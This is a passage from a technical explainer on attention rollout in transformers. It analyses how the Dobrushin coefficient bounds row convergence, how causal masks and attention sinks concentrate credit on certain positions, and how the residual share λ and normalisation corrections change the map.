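The Dobrushin coefficient κ, introduced above for averages over heads, is half the largest summed absolute difference between two rows. It also equals one minus the smallest overlap between two rows, where the overlap is the sum over all columns of the smaller of the two entries. κ is therefore below 1 exactly when every pair of rows gives weight to some common token, as *Support Topology and Gradient Mixing in Sinkhorn Layers* (2026) points out. (Some texts reverse the scale. The Markov–Dobrushin coefficient in *Economic Networks* (2022) is large when the rows are similar.)

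In the two-token example from the first section, the factor for layer 1 has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). They differ by 0.7 in each column, so κ is half of 1.4, or 0.7. The factor for layer 2 has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), so its κ is 0.5. The rollout map has rows (0.725, 0.275) and (0.375, 0.625), and its κ is 0.35, the product of 0.7 and 0.5.

κ also limits how different the tokens can be after mixing. If the two input tokens hold the numbers 0 and 1, the map turns them into 0.275 and 0.625, and the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.35. For any row-stochastic matrix, the gap between the largest and smallest number shrinks to at most κ times its original size.

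### Why multiplication shrinks the difference

For any two row-stochastic matrices,

κ(BA) ≤ κ(B) κ(A)

To see why, take two rows of B. Each row of BA is an average of the rows of A, weighted by the matching row of B. Where the two rows of B overlap, they put the same weight on the same rows of A, so this part cancels when the two rows of BA are subtracted. The remaining weight in each row of B is at most κ(B). It falls on different rows of A, but any two rows of A differ by at most κ(A), so the two rows of BA differ by at most κ(B) times κ(A).

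In the example, the rows of layer 2's factor overlap by 0.25 in each column, or 0.5 in total. Token 1 has 0.5 left, all of it on the first row of layer 1's factor, and token 2 has 0.5 left on the second row. Those rows are 0.7 apart, so the rows of the product are 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 apart. The product rule is always exact for two tokens, but with more tokens the true distance can be much lower than the rule gives.

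The inequality from the section on heads accounts for the identity matrix:

κ(½(I + A)) ≤ ½(1 + κ(A))

The difference between two rows of the factor is half the difference between the corresponding rows of I plus half the difference between the corresponding rows of A. Two different rows of I have no overlap, so they contribute at most ½, and the rows of A contribute at most ½κ(A). For a general attention share λ, the upper bound on the difference is (1−λ) + λκ(A).

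Combining the two inequalities gives an upper bound on κ for the whole map. The table shows this bound when κ(A) is the same in every layer.

| κ(A) in every layer | Limit for one factor | After 12 layers | After 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.00000006 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The choice of λ matters as much as the attention. With κ(A) = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the bound for one factor is 0.9, so the bound after 12 layers is 0.28 instead of 0.03.

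The same bound follows from the binomial distribution of attention steps. A path with k steps contributes a product of k attention matrices, whose κ is at most κ(A)^k, and averaging κ(A)^k over the binomial distribution gives (½(1 + κ(A)))^L. With κ(A) = 0.5 and 12 layers, paths with six or more attention steps carry 61% of the credit but account for less than a fifth of the bound. Most of the difference the bound allows between rows therefore comes from paths that skip attention in more than half of the layers.

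Biccari and colleagues also prove that, with n tokens, a single factor's coefficient κ(½(I + A)) is at least (n−2)/(2(n−1)), which is close to one half when n is large. A bound that multiplies these coefficients therefore can't shrink by much more than half per layer.

### When convergence is not guaranteed

The last row of the table shows that the bound is almost useless when κ(A) stays near 1. The map's rows may still converge, but they don't have to. Suppose each of two tokens gives the other 0.1 of its attention in layer 1, 0.05 in layer 2, and half the previous layer's amount in each later layer. Each layer's factor then has a κ of 1 minus the amount for that layer, and the κ of the map never falls below 0.8, however many layers there are.

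Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, never outputs exact zeros, so without a causal mask κ(A) is below 1 in every layer. The example shows that this is not enough to make the rows alike; κ(A) must also not approach 1 too quickly as depth increases.

Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Attention-Based Graph Neural Networks*, supply such a condition. If the token vectors stay bounded, so do the attention scores, and there is some ε > 0 such that no attention weight between connected tokens ever falls below ε. In a transformer without a mask, every token is connected to every other, so any two rows overlap by at least nε, and

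κ(A) ≤ 1 − nε

This guarantees convergence as depth goes to infinity, but the bound is usually a poor estimate for a real model because it uses only the smallest entry of the matrix and ignores any larger overlap between rows. Suppose there are 100 tokens, and every row gives 0.901 to the same token and 0.001 to each of the others. All the rows are identical, so κ is 0, but the formula gives an upper bound of 0.9. A single entry close to zero anywhere in the matrix pushes the bound close to 1.

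Rola measured the gap in DINOv2, using attention averaged over heads and images. Averaging makes the limit tighter, because it raises entries that are close to zero for a particular head or image. The limit was still 1.06 to 4.5 times the true κ, depending on the layer. The average excess per layer was 24% to 41%, depending on the model. Wu and colleagues need an ε that holds for every head and every input, which would make the limit even looser.

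### The row that all rows approach

When κ is small, every row of the map is close to the common profile v, which is simply the average of all the rows. Biccari and colleagues make this precise. If D is the largest summed absolute difference between any row and v, then

κ(R) ≤ D ≤ 2κ(R)(n−1)/n

The upper limit follows because the difference between a row and the average is the average of that row's differences from all n rows. Its difference from itself is zero, and its differences from the others are at most 2κ. In the two-token example, v is (0.55, 0.45), and each row differs from it by 0.35 in total, the exact value given by the theorem.

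Since v is the average row, its entries are the column sums of the map divided by n. Biccari and colleagues therefore propose the column sums as scores for the input tokens. Once κ is small, the map's n rows contain little more than this one list of scores.

Later layers can't change v much once the rows have converged. Each new row is a weighted average of the existing rows, so if every existing row is within 0.001 of v, all later rows will be too. If the last layer sends all its attention to the position of "key", each token's new row is the average of its old row and the row of "key". Both were already close to v, so the heat map shows almost no sign of the last layer's attention. The common profile of a deep map depends mainly on the attention in the early layers.

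### Identical rows need not be uniform

Even when the rows of a deep rollout map are identical, they can favour some input tokens over others. κ measures only differences between rows, so it doesn't detect this. Biccari and colleagues give two extreme examples where κ = 0. In one matrix, every row spreads its weight evenly over all tokens, and in the other, every row puts all its weight on the first token.

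A less extreme case shows how a lopsided profile arises. Suppose that in every layer, two tokens each give 0.9 of their attention to token 1 and 0.1 to token 2. After 12 layers, both rows of the rollout map are (0.9, 0.1) to three decimal places. If every token attends more to the same few positions in every layer, as happens with attention sinks, the common profile also gives more weight to those positions.

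The profile must be uniform if the columns of every attention matrix also sum to one, which makes the matrix doubly stochastic. The columns of the map then sum to one too, so the average row gives each token a weight of 1/n at any depth, even before the rows converge. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard, 2026) cites the classical result that products of such matrices approach the uniform matrix if they mix the tokens enough.

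The softmax in ordinary attention only makes the rows sum to one, so the attention matrix isn't doubly stochastic. Lapenna and colleagues get doubly stochastic attention by replacing the softmax with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which rescales rows and columns in turn. They also cite Sander and colleagues (2022), who found that ordinary attention matrices tend to move towards double stochasticity during training. If so, training could make the common profile more even, though the opposite happens in the tabular models described below.

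For ordinary attention, the general result is weaker. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) summarises it for graph attention, where the product of the attention matrices approaches a matrix whose rows all equal the same vector u. The values in u can differ from token to token, and the attention matrices can differ between layers. If one layer's matrix were multiplied by itself repeatedly, the rows of the product would approach a limit that can differ from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues criticise an earlier proof for assuming that this limit was the same for every layer.

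Descriptions of attention as a low-pass filter can cause the same confusion. In *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) treat the values across an image's tokens as a signal and argue that repeated attention leaves only its constant component, meaning that every token ends up with the same value. That value need not be the plain average of the inputs. In the example with the row (0.9, 0.1), both tokens end up with 0.9 times the first input plus 0.1 times the second.

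### Tabular models with up to 20 layers

Biccari and colleagues trained transformers to predict people's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. They tested nine depths, from 3 to 20 layers, and ran each with three random seeds. The table gives averages over the seeds for five of these depths. R² is the share of the variation in age that the model explains. The last two columns give the summed absolute difference between v and a uniform row.

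| Layers | κ of the map | ½ to the power of the depth | R² | v to uniform, trained | v to uniform, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.143 | 0.018 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 | 0.69 | 0.151 | 0.018 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 | 0.69 | 0.151 | 0.018 |
| 15 | 0.000054 | 0.000031 | 0.69 | 0.161 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 | 0.69 | 0.131 | 0.018 |

κ falls by a factor of more than 100,000, while accuracy hardly changes. The typical error in predicted age stays between 7.5 and 7.6 years. By 11 layers, no row differs from v by more than about 0.001 in total, so the map for albumin looks the same as the map for glucose.

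The third column helps explain how fast κ falls. If every attention matrix had identical rows, the rows of the map would differ only through the path that never uses attention. That path has a weight of (½)^L at depth L, so κ would be exactly (½)^L. The measured values are only 1.4 to 1.8 times as large at every depth, so κ almost exactly halves with each layer.

The speed of convergence therefore depends mostly on rollout's fixed ½. With the same attention matrices and λ = 0.2, the equivalent figure after 20 layers would be 0.8^20, or about 0.01, instead of roughly a millionth. These models' attention rows may be unusually similar. The experiments also don't show whether training speeds up the convergence, because Biccari and colleagues report κ only for the trained models.

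They did compare the profiles, and training clearly changes them, though the trained profile is only mildly uneven. With 72 features, an even share is about 0.014. A distance of 0.15 from uniform means the average feature's share differs from that by about 15%, compared with about 2% in an untrained model.

The profile's unevenness doesn't grow steadily with depth, which makes sense if the early layers largely settle it. In the untrained models, the average distance from uniform is identical to six decimal places at every depth from 11 layers upwards, presumably because models with the same seed start with the same early layers and the extra layers have no visible effect.

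An uneven profile could reflect which measurements matter to the model, but the evidence is mixed. Biccari and colleagues compared the column sums with GradientExplainer, which uses gradients to estimate each measurement's effect on the prediction. On average, the two methods agreed on 50–78% of their six highest-ranked measurements, depending on depth, compared with about 8% for two random rankings. Over all 72 measurements, however, the two methods' rankings were almost uncorrelated. Rollout rankings from different seeds had correlations of roughly 0.65 to 0.80 and were less stable than those from GradientExplainer.

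On a second dataset, with 18 features generated by ChatGPT, κ declined similarly and the profile was uneven. This result adds little independent support, because nobody knows which of the dataset's features should matter.

### How often the limit for one layer is exact

The upper bound in κ(½(I + A)) ≤ ½(1 + κ(A)) can be much larger than the actual value. Rola's extreme case has two tokens that attend only to each other. The attention matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so its κ is 1 and the bound is also 1. But averaging the matrix with the identity turns both rows into (0.5, 0.5), so κ(½(I + A)) is 0.

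The swap fails the condition for exactness given in the section on heads, because each token receives more attention from the other than from itself.

The table below gives the percentage of cases in which the limit is exact, where a case is one layer on one input. It uses attention averaged over heads, as rollout does. The middle column covers only image patches, words or table features. The last column also includes special tokens such as CLS, separators and registers (extra learned tokens that some image models add to the input).

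| Model | Without special tokens | With special tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 100 | 91.2 |
| DINOv2-B | 99.9 | 83.8 |
| DINOv2-L | 99.98 | 81.9 |
| DINOv2-B, no registers | 99.95 | 97.4 |
| DeiT-B | 90.9 | 90.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.4 | 64.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 99.7 | 89.7 |
| DistilBERT | 100 | 96.8 |
| FT-Transformer, Higgs data | 44.4 | 32.3 |
| FT-Transformer, housing data, 3 blocks | 18.7 | 16.1 |
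| FT-Transformer, housing data, 6 blocks | 11.3 | 9.8 |

When Rola built random matrices that sometimes included an attention sink and extra attention from each token to itself, 58–63% of them met the condition, about twice the rate for ordinary random matrices. Extra self-attention helps explain the high rates in trained models, but Rola found no simple property that accounts for all of them. It is also unclear why the two image classifiers, DeiT-B and ViT-B/16, fail the condition mainly in their later layers.

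Most failures in the pretrained models are small. The median failure overstates attention's part of the coefficient, ½κ(A), by 3.7% in ViT-B/16 and 1.6% in DeiT-B, compared with 23% to 38% in the housing models. A failure can't be larger than the attention weights that violate the condition, and individual weights tend to be larger with 8 features than with 196 image patches.

### Why exact factors still give a loose bound

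Even if the limit is exact in every layer, the bound on the finished map can be far too high. Suppose there are four tokens. In layer 1, tokens 1 and 2 attend only to each other, and so do tokens 3 and 4. In layer 2, tokens 1 and 3 attend only to each other, and so do tokens 2 and 4.

| Token | Row of layer 1's factor | Row of layer 2's factor | Row of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½, ½, 0, 0 | ½, 0, ½, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
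| 2 | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 0, ½, 0, ½ | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| 3 | 0, 0, ½, ½ | ½, 0, ½, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| 4 | 0, 0, ½, ½ | 0, ½, 0, ½ | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |

Both factors have κ = 1, as the single-layer inequality predicts, so the bound on the map is also 1. But the map's rows are identical after two layers. Layer 1 removes the differences within two pairs of tokens, and layer 2 removes the rest. κ measures only the difference between the two most different rows, so the product of the coefficients doesn't reflect which differences each layer removes.

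A high bound is therefore no evidence that the rows of a map are different. A low bound does show that they are alike.

### Measured maps in DINOv2

Rola computed the rollout maps of three DINOv2 models on 512 images and averaged the maps over the images before calculating κ. The bound in the last column is calculated for each image, then averaged.

| Model | Layers | κ of the averaged map | Mean bound for single images |
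|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 12 | 0.093 | 0.44 |
| DINOv2-B | 12 | 0.075 | 0.36 |
| DINOv2-L | 24 | 0.0022 | 0.065 |

The averaged map for DINOv2-L has almost identical rows, although the model's patch features work well for tasks that depend on telling patches apart. Depth explains much of why its κ is lower than DINOv2-B's. If the rows in DINOv2-B kept converging at the same average rate for another 12 layers, its κ would be about 0.006.

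The rows converge much more slowly here than in the tabular models, where the κ of the averaged map was already 0.00076 at 11 layers. A bound of 0.44 after 12 layers corresponds to an attention coefficient of about 0.87 in a typical layer, and the equivalent for DINOv2-L is about 0.78. The attention rows in these models differ far more than in the illustrative case of κ(A) = 0.5.

The κ values for the averaged maps also can't be read as values for a single image, because averaging over images, like averaging over heads, can make κ lower than the mean of the individual values but not higher. The same caution applies to the figures from Biccari and colleagues, who also averaged their maps over the test set.

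For DINOv2-L, the mean κ over single images must lie between 0.0022 and 0.065. Even at the upper end, the rows of a typical image's map would be fairly similar. For DINOv2-B, the range is from 0.075 to 0.36, so the heat maps of different patches could still differ clearly. People usually inspect the map for one input, so the single-image value matters more in practice, but Rola doesn't report it.

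A single unusual token can also keep κ high when all the other rows agree. Rola tested this on DINOv2's attention matrices, averaged over heads and images, with special tokens included. In 26 of the 48 layers across the three models, the token with the largest effect on κ was a register or CLS token, and leaving it out of the comparison lowered κ by up to 0.16. In the other layers, it was an ordinary patch, and leaving it out changed κ by at most a few thousandths.

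### Why the 2020 maps grew more distinctive

Abnar and Zuidema describe a seemingly opposite pattern. In their six-layer model, raw attention became almost uniform above layer three, while the rollout patterns became "more distinctive" in the higher layers.

The two observations are compatible if "distinctive" refers to contrasts between input tokens within a row, because κ measures contrasts between rows. As the rows converge to an uneven profile, a heat map of the whole table loses its diagonal, which shows each token's credit for itself, and develops vertical stripes at the input tokens with the most credit. Each row then has a clear pattern, but the pattern is nearly the same in every row. A plot of only the CLS row, like several in the paper, shows the pattern but not that the other rows share it.

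Attention in the upper layers is nearly uniform, so the effect is easy to calculate. If a layer's attention is exactly uniform, each token's new row is half its old row and half the average of all the old rows. The average row v stays the same, and every row moves halfway towards it. Three such layers reduce κ to an eighth of its value. The contrasts visible in v at layer 6 would then come entirely from the attention in layers 1 to 3.

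This may also explain part of rollout's improvement with depth. Its correlation with blank-out rose from 0.51 at layer 3 to 0.71 at layer 6, although attention in those upper layers was nearly uniform in the plotted examples. If it was as uniform across the test set, the gain came mostly from moving the CLS row towards the average row, which also reduces the weight on CLS itself. The average row would then have been a better guide to the important words than the CLS row.

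In most cases, six layers are also too few to make the rows indistinguishable. With κ(A) = 0.5 in every layer, the bound after six layers is still 0.18. Even if every attention matrix had identical rows, κ of the rollout map would be 0.016 after six layers, about 64 times its value after 12.

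## Why the shared row often favours certain positions

In a decoder, the causal mask determines the shared row. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row of the rollout map gives it a share of 1 and every other token a share of 0, however many layers there are. If all the rows become alike, the others must therefore approach the first token's row.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and in each of 12 layers every token attends equally to itself and the tokens before it. The attention rows are then (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The table shows the finished map's rows for rollout's usual attention share and for a smaller one.

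| Row of the map | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.968, 0.032, 0 | 0.460, 0.540, 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.944, 0.048, 0.008 | 0.356, 0.207, 0.437 |

No token in any layer attends more to the first token than to the others it can attend to. Yet at λ = 0.5, the first token receives 94% of the weight in the last token's rollout row.

Tracing token 3's credit backwards from the last layer shows why. In each layer, token 3 keeps two thirds of the credit it still holds, half through the identity matrix and a sixth through its attention to itself. It passes a sixth to each of tokens 1 and 2. Token 2 keeps three quarters of its credit and passes the rest to token 1. The mask lets credit move only towards the start of the text, so whatever reaches token 1 stays there. After 12 layers, token 3 has (2/3)^12, or 0.8%, of the credit left.

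At λ = 0.1, token 3 keeps 93% of its credit per layer and still has 44% after 12 layers. At that depth, its row is high at both ends and low in the middle. This shape disappears with more layers, and after 60 the row is (0.924, 0.060, 0.016).

The effect is also strong in longer texts. With even attention, one attention step halves the average distance between the credit and the first token, so a layer with attention share λ multiplies this distance by 1 − λ/2. For the last of 1,000 tokens in a 36-layer decoder, λ = 0.5 reduces the distance from 999 positions to an average of 0.03, so at least 97% of the credit is on the first token. At λ = 0.1, the average is still about 158 positions.

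In a decoder, smoothing of the rollout map and domination by the first token are therefore the same thing. Rola notes that κ is at least one minus the smallest weight that any token gives the first one, and excludes decoders from the tests for this reason. In fact, κ equals this bound, because any two rows overlap by at least the smaller of their weights on the first token. In the three-token example, κ is 0.056 at λ = 0.5 and 0.644 at λ = 0.1.

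### Collapse with attention alone

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that credit also collapses onto the first token when attention is uneven. The proof uses a model with one head per layer and no MLPs, normalisation or residual connections. Each layer replaces each token vector with an attention-weighted average of the token vectors, multiplied by a value matrix.

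The analysis assumes that the query and key matrices stay below some fixed size in every layer, and that the running product of the value matrices does too. Under these assumptions, every visible token gets a weight of at least some ε > 0 in every layer, as in the 2023 result by Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues.

Under these assumptions, the share of any token's credit that goes to input token j, for j > 1, is at most

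C(1 − (j−1)ε)^t

where C is a constant below 1 and t is the number of layers after the first. To see why, consider all the credit held by token j and the tokens after it. Each of these tokens gives at least ε of its attention to each of the j−1 tokens before j. Every layer therefore moves at least (j−1)ε of this credit to earlier tokens, and the mask prevents it from returning.

The theorem is about the limit of infinite depth, and its bound is of little use for ordinary models. In a text of 1,000 tokens, ε can't exceed 0.001, because the last token's 1,000 weights must sum to one. The factor for token 2 therefore shrinks by at most 0.1% per layer and is still at least about 0.9 after 100 layers. But collapse can be much faster than the bound implies. With even attention and no residual connections, 15 layers put at least 97% of the last token's credit on the first of 1,000 tokens.

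Restricting how far back a token can attend delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. With a sliding window, each token attends only to itself and a fixed number of tokens immediately before it, but credit still reaches the start of the text through a chain of intermediate tokens. If all tokens, including the first K, can attend to every one of the first K tokens, credit converges on that whole prefix, and each prefix token keeps a positive share.

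Many decoders also use a positional encoding that favours nearby tokens. ALiBi, for example, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. If the penalty is m per position, the weight within one layer falls roughly as e^(−mx) at distance x. But the number of paths between two tokens rises with their distance, since the steps between them can be divided among the layers in more ways. Wu and colleagues find that the product of the two peaks at a distance of about

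x* = t/(e^m − 1)

With m = 0.8, the peak is about 9 tokens back after 12 layers and 19 after 24. Adding layers moves the peak towards the start of the sequence, even though every layer favours the nearest tokens.

The same paper reports experiments on small attention-only networks trained to find a matching item in a list and return its label. The test placed identical items at two positions, changed which one had the correct label, and compared the accuracies. Deeper networks showed a stronger bias towards earlier items with every positional encoding tested, even though the training data had no such bias. This supports the idea that stacking causal layers affects what a model uses, as well as its rollout map.

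Wu and colleagues also connect the theorem to attention sinks. They cite experiments by Gu and colleagues in which sinks appeared at the first token of the whole text under a sliding-window mask and at all the prefix tokens under a prefix mask. The theorem predicts that credit will accumulate at these same positions. But sinks occur within a single layer, while the theorem is about the product of many layers. In the three-token example, the first token gets nearly all the credit even though no token attends to it more than to any other token it can see. The matching positions suggest a connection, but they don't explain why a head learns to attend to a sink.

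The theorem leaves out residual connections. According to Herasimchyk and colleagues, the 2025 paper does examine them empirically. It also identifies as an open problem why influence doesn't collapse onto the first token in deep pretrained models the way the theory predicts.

### What the residual connection changes

Herasimchyk and colleagues extend the theorem to layers of the form (1−λ_l)I + λ_l A_l, where each layer has its own attention share λ_l. They assume that the query and key matrices and the positional biases stay bounded, and that the value matrices don't enlarge the token vectors too much in total. The outcome then depends on the sum of the attention shares as the number of layers grows without limit:

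- If the sum is infinite, all credit moves to the first token.
- If the sum is finite, every token keeps a positive share of its own credit.

Suppose λ starts at one half in the three-token example and halves with each further layer. The λ values add up to 1, and the last token keeps about 47% of its credit no matter how many layers there are. A constant λ of 0.01 would eventually move all the credit to the first token, because its sum over the layers grows without limit.

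Standard rollout always falls in the collapsing case, because L layers with λ = ½ give a sum of L/2. Adding the identity matrix slows the collapse but does not prevent it.

But the theorem doesn't show that real models avoid the collapse. Every real model has a finite number of layers, so its attention shares always have a finite sum. Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore don't claim that the measured shares would have a finite sum if the models were made ever deeper. For an actual model, the size of the sum matters more than whether it would be infinite in the limit. In the proof, the share on token j > 1 is at most e^(−(j−1)εS), where S is the sum of the attention shares. For 36 layers, S is 18 at λ = 0.5 and 3.6 at λ = 0.1.

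Rollout's error has a predictable direction at any depth if attention meets one condition. For any number k, a later token must never give the first k positions a larger total share of its attention than an earlier token does. Uniform attention meets this condition because later tokens divide their attention among more tokens. Under this condition, raising λ in any layer can only move the last token's credit towards the start of the text. Standard rollout sets λ to one half, so if that is higher than the true share in every layer, it must place the credit too early.

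Attention averaged over many texts comes very close to meeting this condition. The condition failed in at most one in a million comparisons for models with ALiBi, and in 0.42% for models with RoPE, an encoding that rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The RoPE comparisons used weights that also account for the value vectors. In a single text, a later token may well attend to an early word that the tokens between them barely attend to, so this result is much more reliable for average profiles than for one heat map.

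### Profiles that are high at both ends

The three-token row at λ = 0.1 has a shape that researchers often report for language models, in which the beginning and end of a text matter more than the middle. The row has this shape because the mask moves credit to the first token, while the residual connection leaves some with the last.

The last token's credit depends heavily on λ. Suppose a 36-layer decoder reads 256 tokens, and the last token gives itself a tenth of its attention in every layer. At λ = 0.1, it keeps 0.91^36 of its credit, or about 3.4%, which is almost nine times an even share. At λ = 0.5, it keeps 0.55^36, less than one billionth. Standard rollout therefore removes the peak at the end of the text even if the model has one.

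Herasimchyk and colleagues give a condition that guarantees the first and last tokens more credit than the average token between them. They prove it for a simplified rollout that uses the same attention matrix in every layer and replaces a few large steps with many very small ones. If the last token in the example also gives 0.3 of its attention to the first, the guarantee holds as long as the attention shares sum to less than about 6.6. Over 36 layers, a λ of 0.1 stays within this limit but a λ of 0.5 exceeds it.

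*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) independently reaches a similar conclusion, using uniform causal attention and the same λ in every layer. Without residual connections, credit collapses onto the first token, and adding them restores the peak at the end. But Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that for long texts, this model gives a curve that declines from the start, plus a single spike at the last position. Uniform attention gives the second-to-last token no advantage for being near the end. A broader rise over the last part of the text requires attention that favours recent tokens, as ALiBi does.

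The title refers to the "lost in the middle" problem, in which language models make less use of information from the middle of a long text. The evidence doesn't show that the shape of the rollout profile explains this problem. In the small networks trained by Wu and colleagues, accuracy was lowest in the middle only when the training data placed the answers at both ends, and this pattern did not appear when the data had no positional bias. Herasimchyk and colleagues also leave to future work the question of how their profiles relate to performance on retrieval tasks.

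### Comparison with influence in trained decoders

In an earlier version of their paper, Herasimchyk and colleagues compared rollout profiles with each position's influence, measured by gradients. The table gives rank correlations for two of the models.

| Model | Layers | Without residual connections | With measured λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | 70 | −0.57 | 0.91 |
| MPT-7B | 32 | −0.43 | 0.88 |

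Without residual connections, the profile tends to rank the positions in the wrong order. Measuring λ, as described in the section on the identity matrix, reverses this tendency.

Like the distances reported earlier, these correlations are for average profiles (here over 1,000 texts), not for single texts. They cover only models with ALiBi, whose fixed distance penalty makes an average profile easier to predict. They also use gradients as the standard of comparison. A rank correlation ignores the amounts of credit, so it could be high even if nearly all the credit were on one token.

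The current version's distances from the gradient profiles, given earlier as averages, also show the effect of depth when broken down by model. In all four models with 48 or more layers, the distance with λ = ½ is the same to two decimal places as with no residual connection. In the six models with 28 to 36 layers, setting λ = ½ lowers the distance by at most 0.05. The theory predicts this pattern because the collapse is more complete in deeper models.

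These distances also show where the influence is. If all of a profile's credit is on the first token, its distance from another profile equals the other profile's average position in the text. In BLOOM-176B, the distance between the rollout and gradient profiles is 0.65, both without residual connections and with λ = ½. If both rollout profiles have essentially collapsed onto the first token, the average influence is almost two thirds of the way through the text according to the gradients, but at the start according to rollout.

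### Sinks and special tokens in models without a mask

In an encoder or image model, no mask favours any position, but sinks can still make the common profile very uneven.

Suppose that in every layer, each ordinary token gives a sink a share a of its attention, and the sink gives the other tokens a share b of its own. As layers are added, the sink's share of the common profile approaches

a/(a + b)

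With a = 0.5, the sink ends up with half the credit if b is also 0.5, and with 83% if b is 0.1. If b is 0, as it is for the first token under a causal mask, the sink gets all the credit. The limit doesn't depend on λ, as long as λ is the same in every layer and above zero. A smaller λ only makes the map approach the limit more slowly.

This formula requires the same attention pattern in every layer. Real sinks are often stronger in some layers than in others, and the early layers largely determine the common profile. Clark and colleagues (2019), whom Rola cites, found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to separators, but this doesn't mean that a separator gets half the credit in BERT's rollout map.

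For example, a 12-layer encoder might have 100 tokens, one of which is a separator. In five of the layers, half of every token's attention goes to the separator and the rest is spread evenly over all 100 tokens. In the other seven layers, all of the attention is spread evenly. The table shows the separator's share of the average row after 12 layers, depending on where those five layers are.

| Layers with strong attention to the separator | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
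|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.025 | 0.12 |

At λ = 0.5, rollout gives the separator almost 20 times as much credit if it attracts attention in the first five layers as it does if this happens in layers 6 to 10. After five layers of even attention, only about 4% of the credit in the separator's own row still goes to the separator token, and the rest is spread over the whole text. Tokens that attend to the separator's position in layers 6 to 10 therefore mostly pick up this mixture, which rollout credits to the original words.

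A smaller λ reduces this difference because more of the credit in the separator's row stays on the separator. The mixing ratios that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT are closer to 0.2 than to 0.5. Standard rollout may therefore hide a late sink that would stand out more with a more realistic λ.

There is some indirect evidence that special tokens attract unusual attention in trained models. Rola's condition for an exact bound on κ can fail when one of the two tokens whose rows differ most is a sink. The condition failed in 732 cases across RoBERTa and DistilBERT when special tokens were included, and removing the tokens at the start and end of each text eliminated 713 of those failures. RoBERTa's failures were mainly in layers 9 and 12, where a sink should have relatively little effect on the common profile.

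In the DINOv2 models with registers, by contrast, nearly every image failed the condition in layer 1, and removing the special tokens eliminated almost all of the failures. A strong sink in the first layer could strongly affect the map. But the test doesn't show which token of the pair attracted the attention, or how much it received from the rest of the image. The large effect of registers on κ, described earlier, doesn't answer these questions either, because it reflects where the registers attend, not how much attention they receive.

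As Rola explains, Darcet and colleagues (2024) introduced registers because image models otherwise use a few patches to store information about the whole image. If other tokens attend heavily to such a patch in the early layers, the rollout map will highlight it even if that part of the picture is irrelevant.

The common profile can also favour ordinary words rather than a fixed position or special token. In one sentence from the 2020 tests, Abnar and Zuidema found relatively high rollout weights on both "article", the subject of the missing verb, and "systems", another noun that could have misled the model. The profiles in the tabular models of Biccari and colleagues were only mildly uneven. Rola's tests did not measure how much credit special tokens receive in a finished rollout map, so how often they dominate without a mask remains unclear. Summing the columns of a model's map would show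 whether they dominate in that model.

### Normalising by receptive field

To counter the bias towards initial tokens in decoders, Abnar and Zuidema recommend that users first "normalize based on the receptive field of attention". They give no formula, but a natural interpretation is to correct for the number of tokens that can attend to each input token. In the three-token example, three tokens can attend to token 1, two to token 2, and only one to token 3.

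One way to do this is to divide each attention weight by the number of tokens that can see its target, then rescale the rows before rollout. This changes token 3's attention from (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) to about (0.18, 0.27, 0.55). Another option is to apply the same division to the last row of the finished map. A more drastic correction would divide that row by the row even attention would produce, to show which tokens receive more credit than the mask alone would give them. The table compares the results after 12 layers at λ = 0.5, with each row rescaled to sum to one.

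| Correction | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.008 |
| Divide the attention weights before rollout | 0.838 | 0.117 | 0.045 |
| Divide the finished row | 0.909 | 0.069 | 0.022 |
| Divide by the row for even attention | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Correcting the attention weights doesn't remove the cause of the collapse, because token 1 still attends only to itself and the other tokens still attend to it. With enough layers, the last row again approaches (1, 0, 0). Dividing the finished row by 3, 2 and 1 doesn't help much either, because these divisors stay the same while the imbalance grows with depth.

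Dividing by the row for even attention removes the bias in this example, but only because the example uses even attention. The correction is also very sensitive to small changes in attention. If token 3 gives itself half of its attention instead of a third and divides the rest evenly, the uncorrected row is (0.905, 0.063, 0.032) and the corrected row is (0.150, 0.207, 0.643). Token 3's corrected share rises from a third to almost two thirds because the correction divides by a baseline of only 0.008. With more layers, the baseline gets smaller and the correction becomes more sensitive.

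The credit on the first token also may not always need correcting. In the frozen-attention model where rollout is exact, 94.4% of the last token's final vector would come from the first token's input vector, so normalising the row would make a correct map wrong. In a trained decoder, if the first token gets too much credit because the true λ is 0.1, it is better to compute rollout with that λ. Normalising the finished row for λ = 0.5 can't recover the (0.356, 0.207, 0.437) that λ = 0.1 would give.

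## A smoothed map does not show a smoothed model

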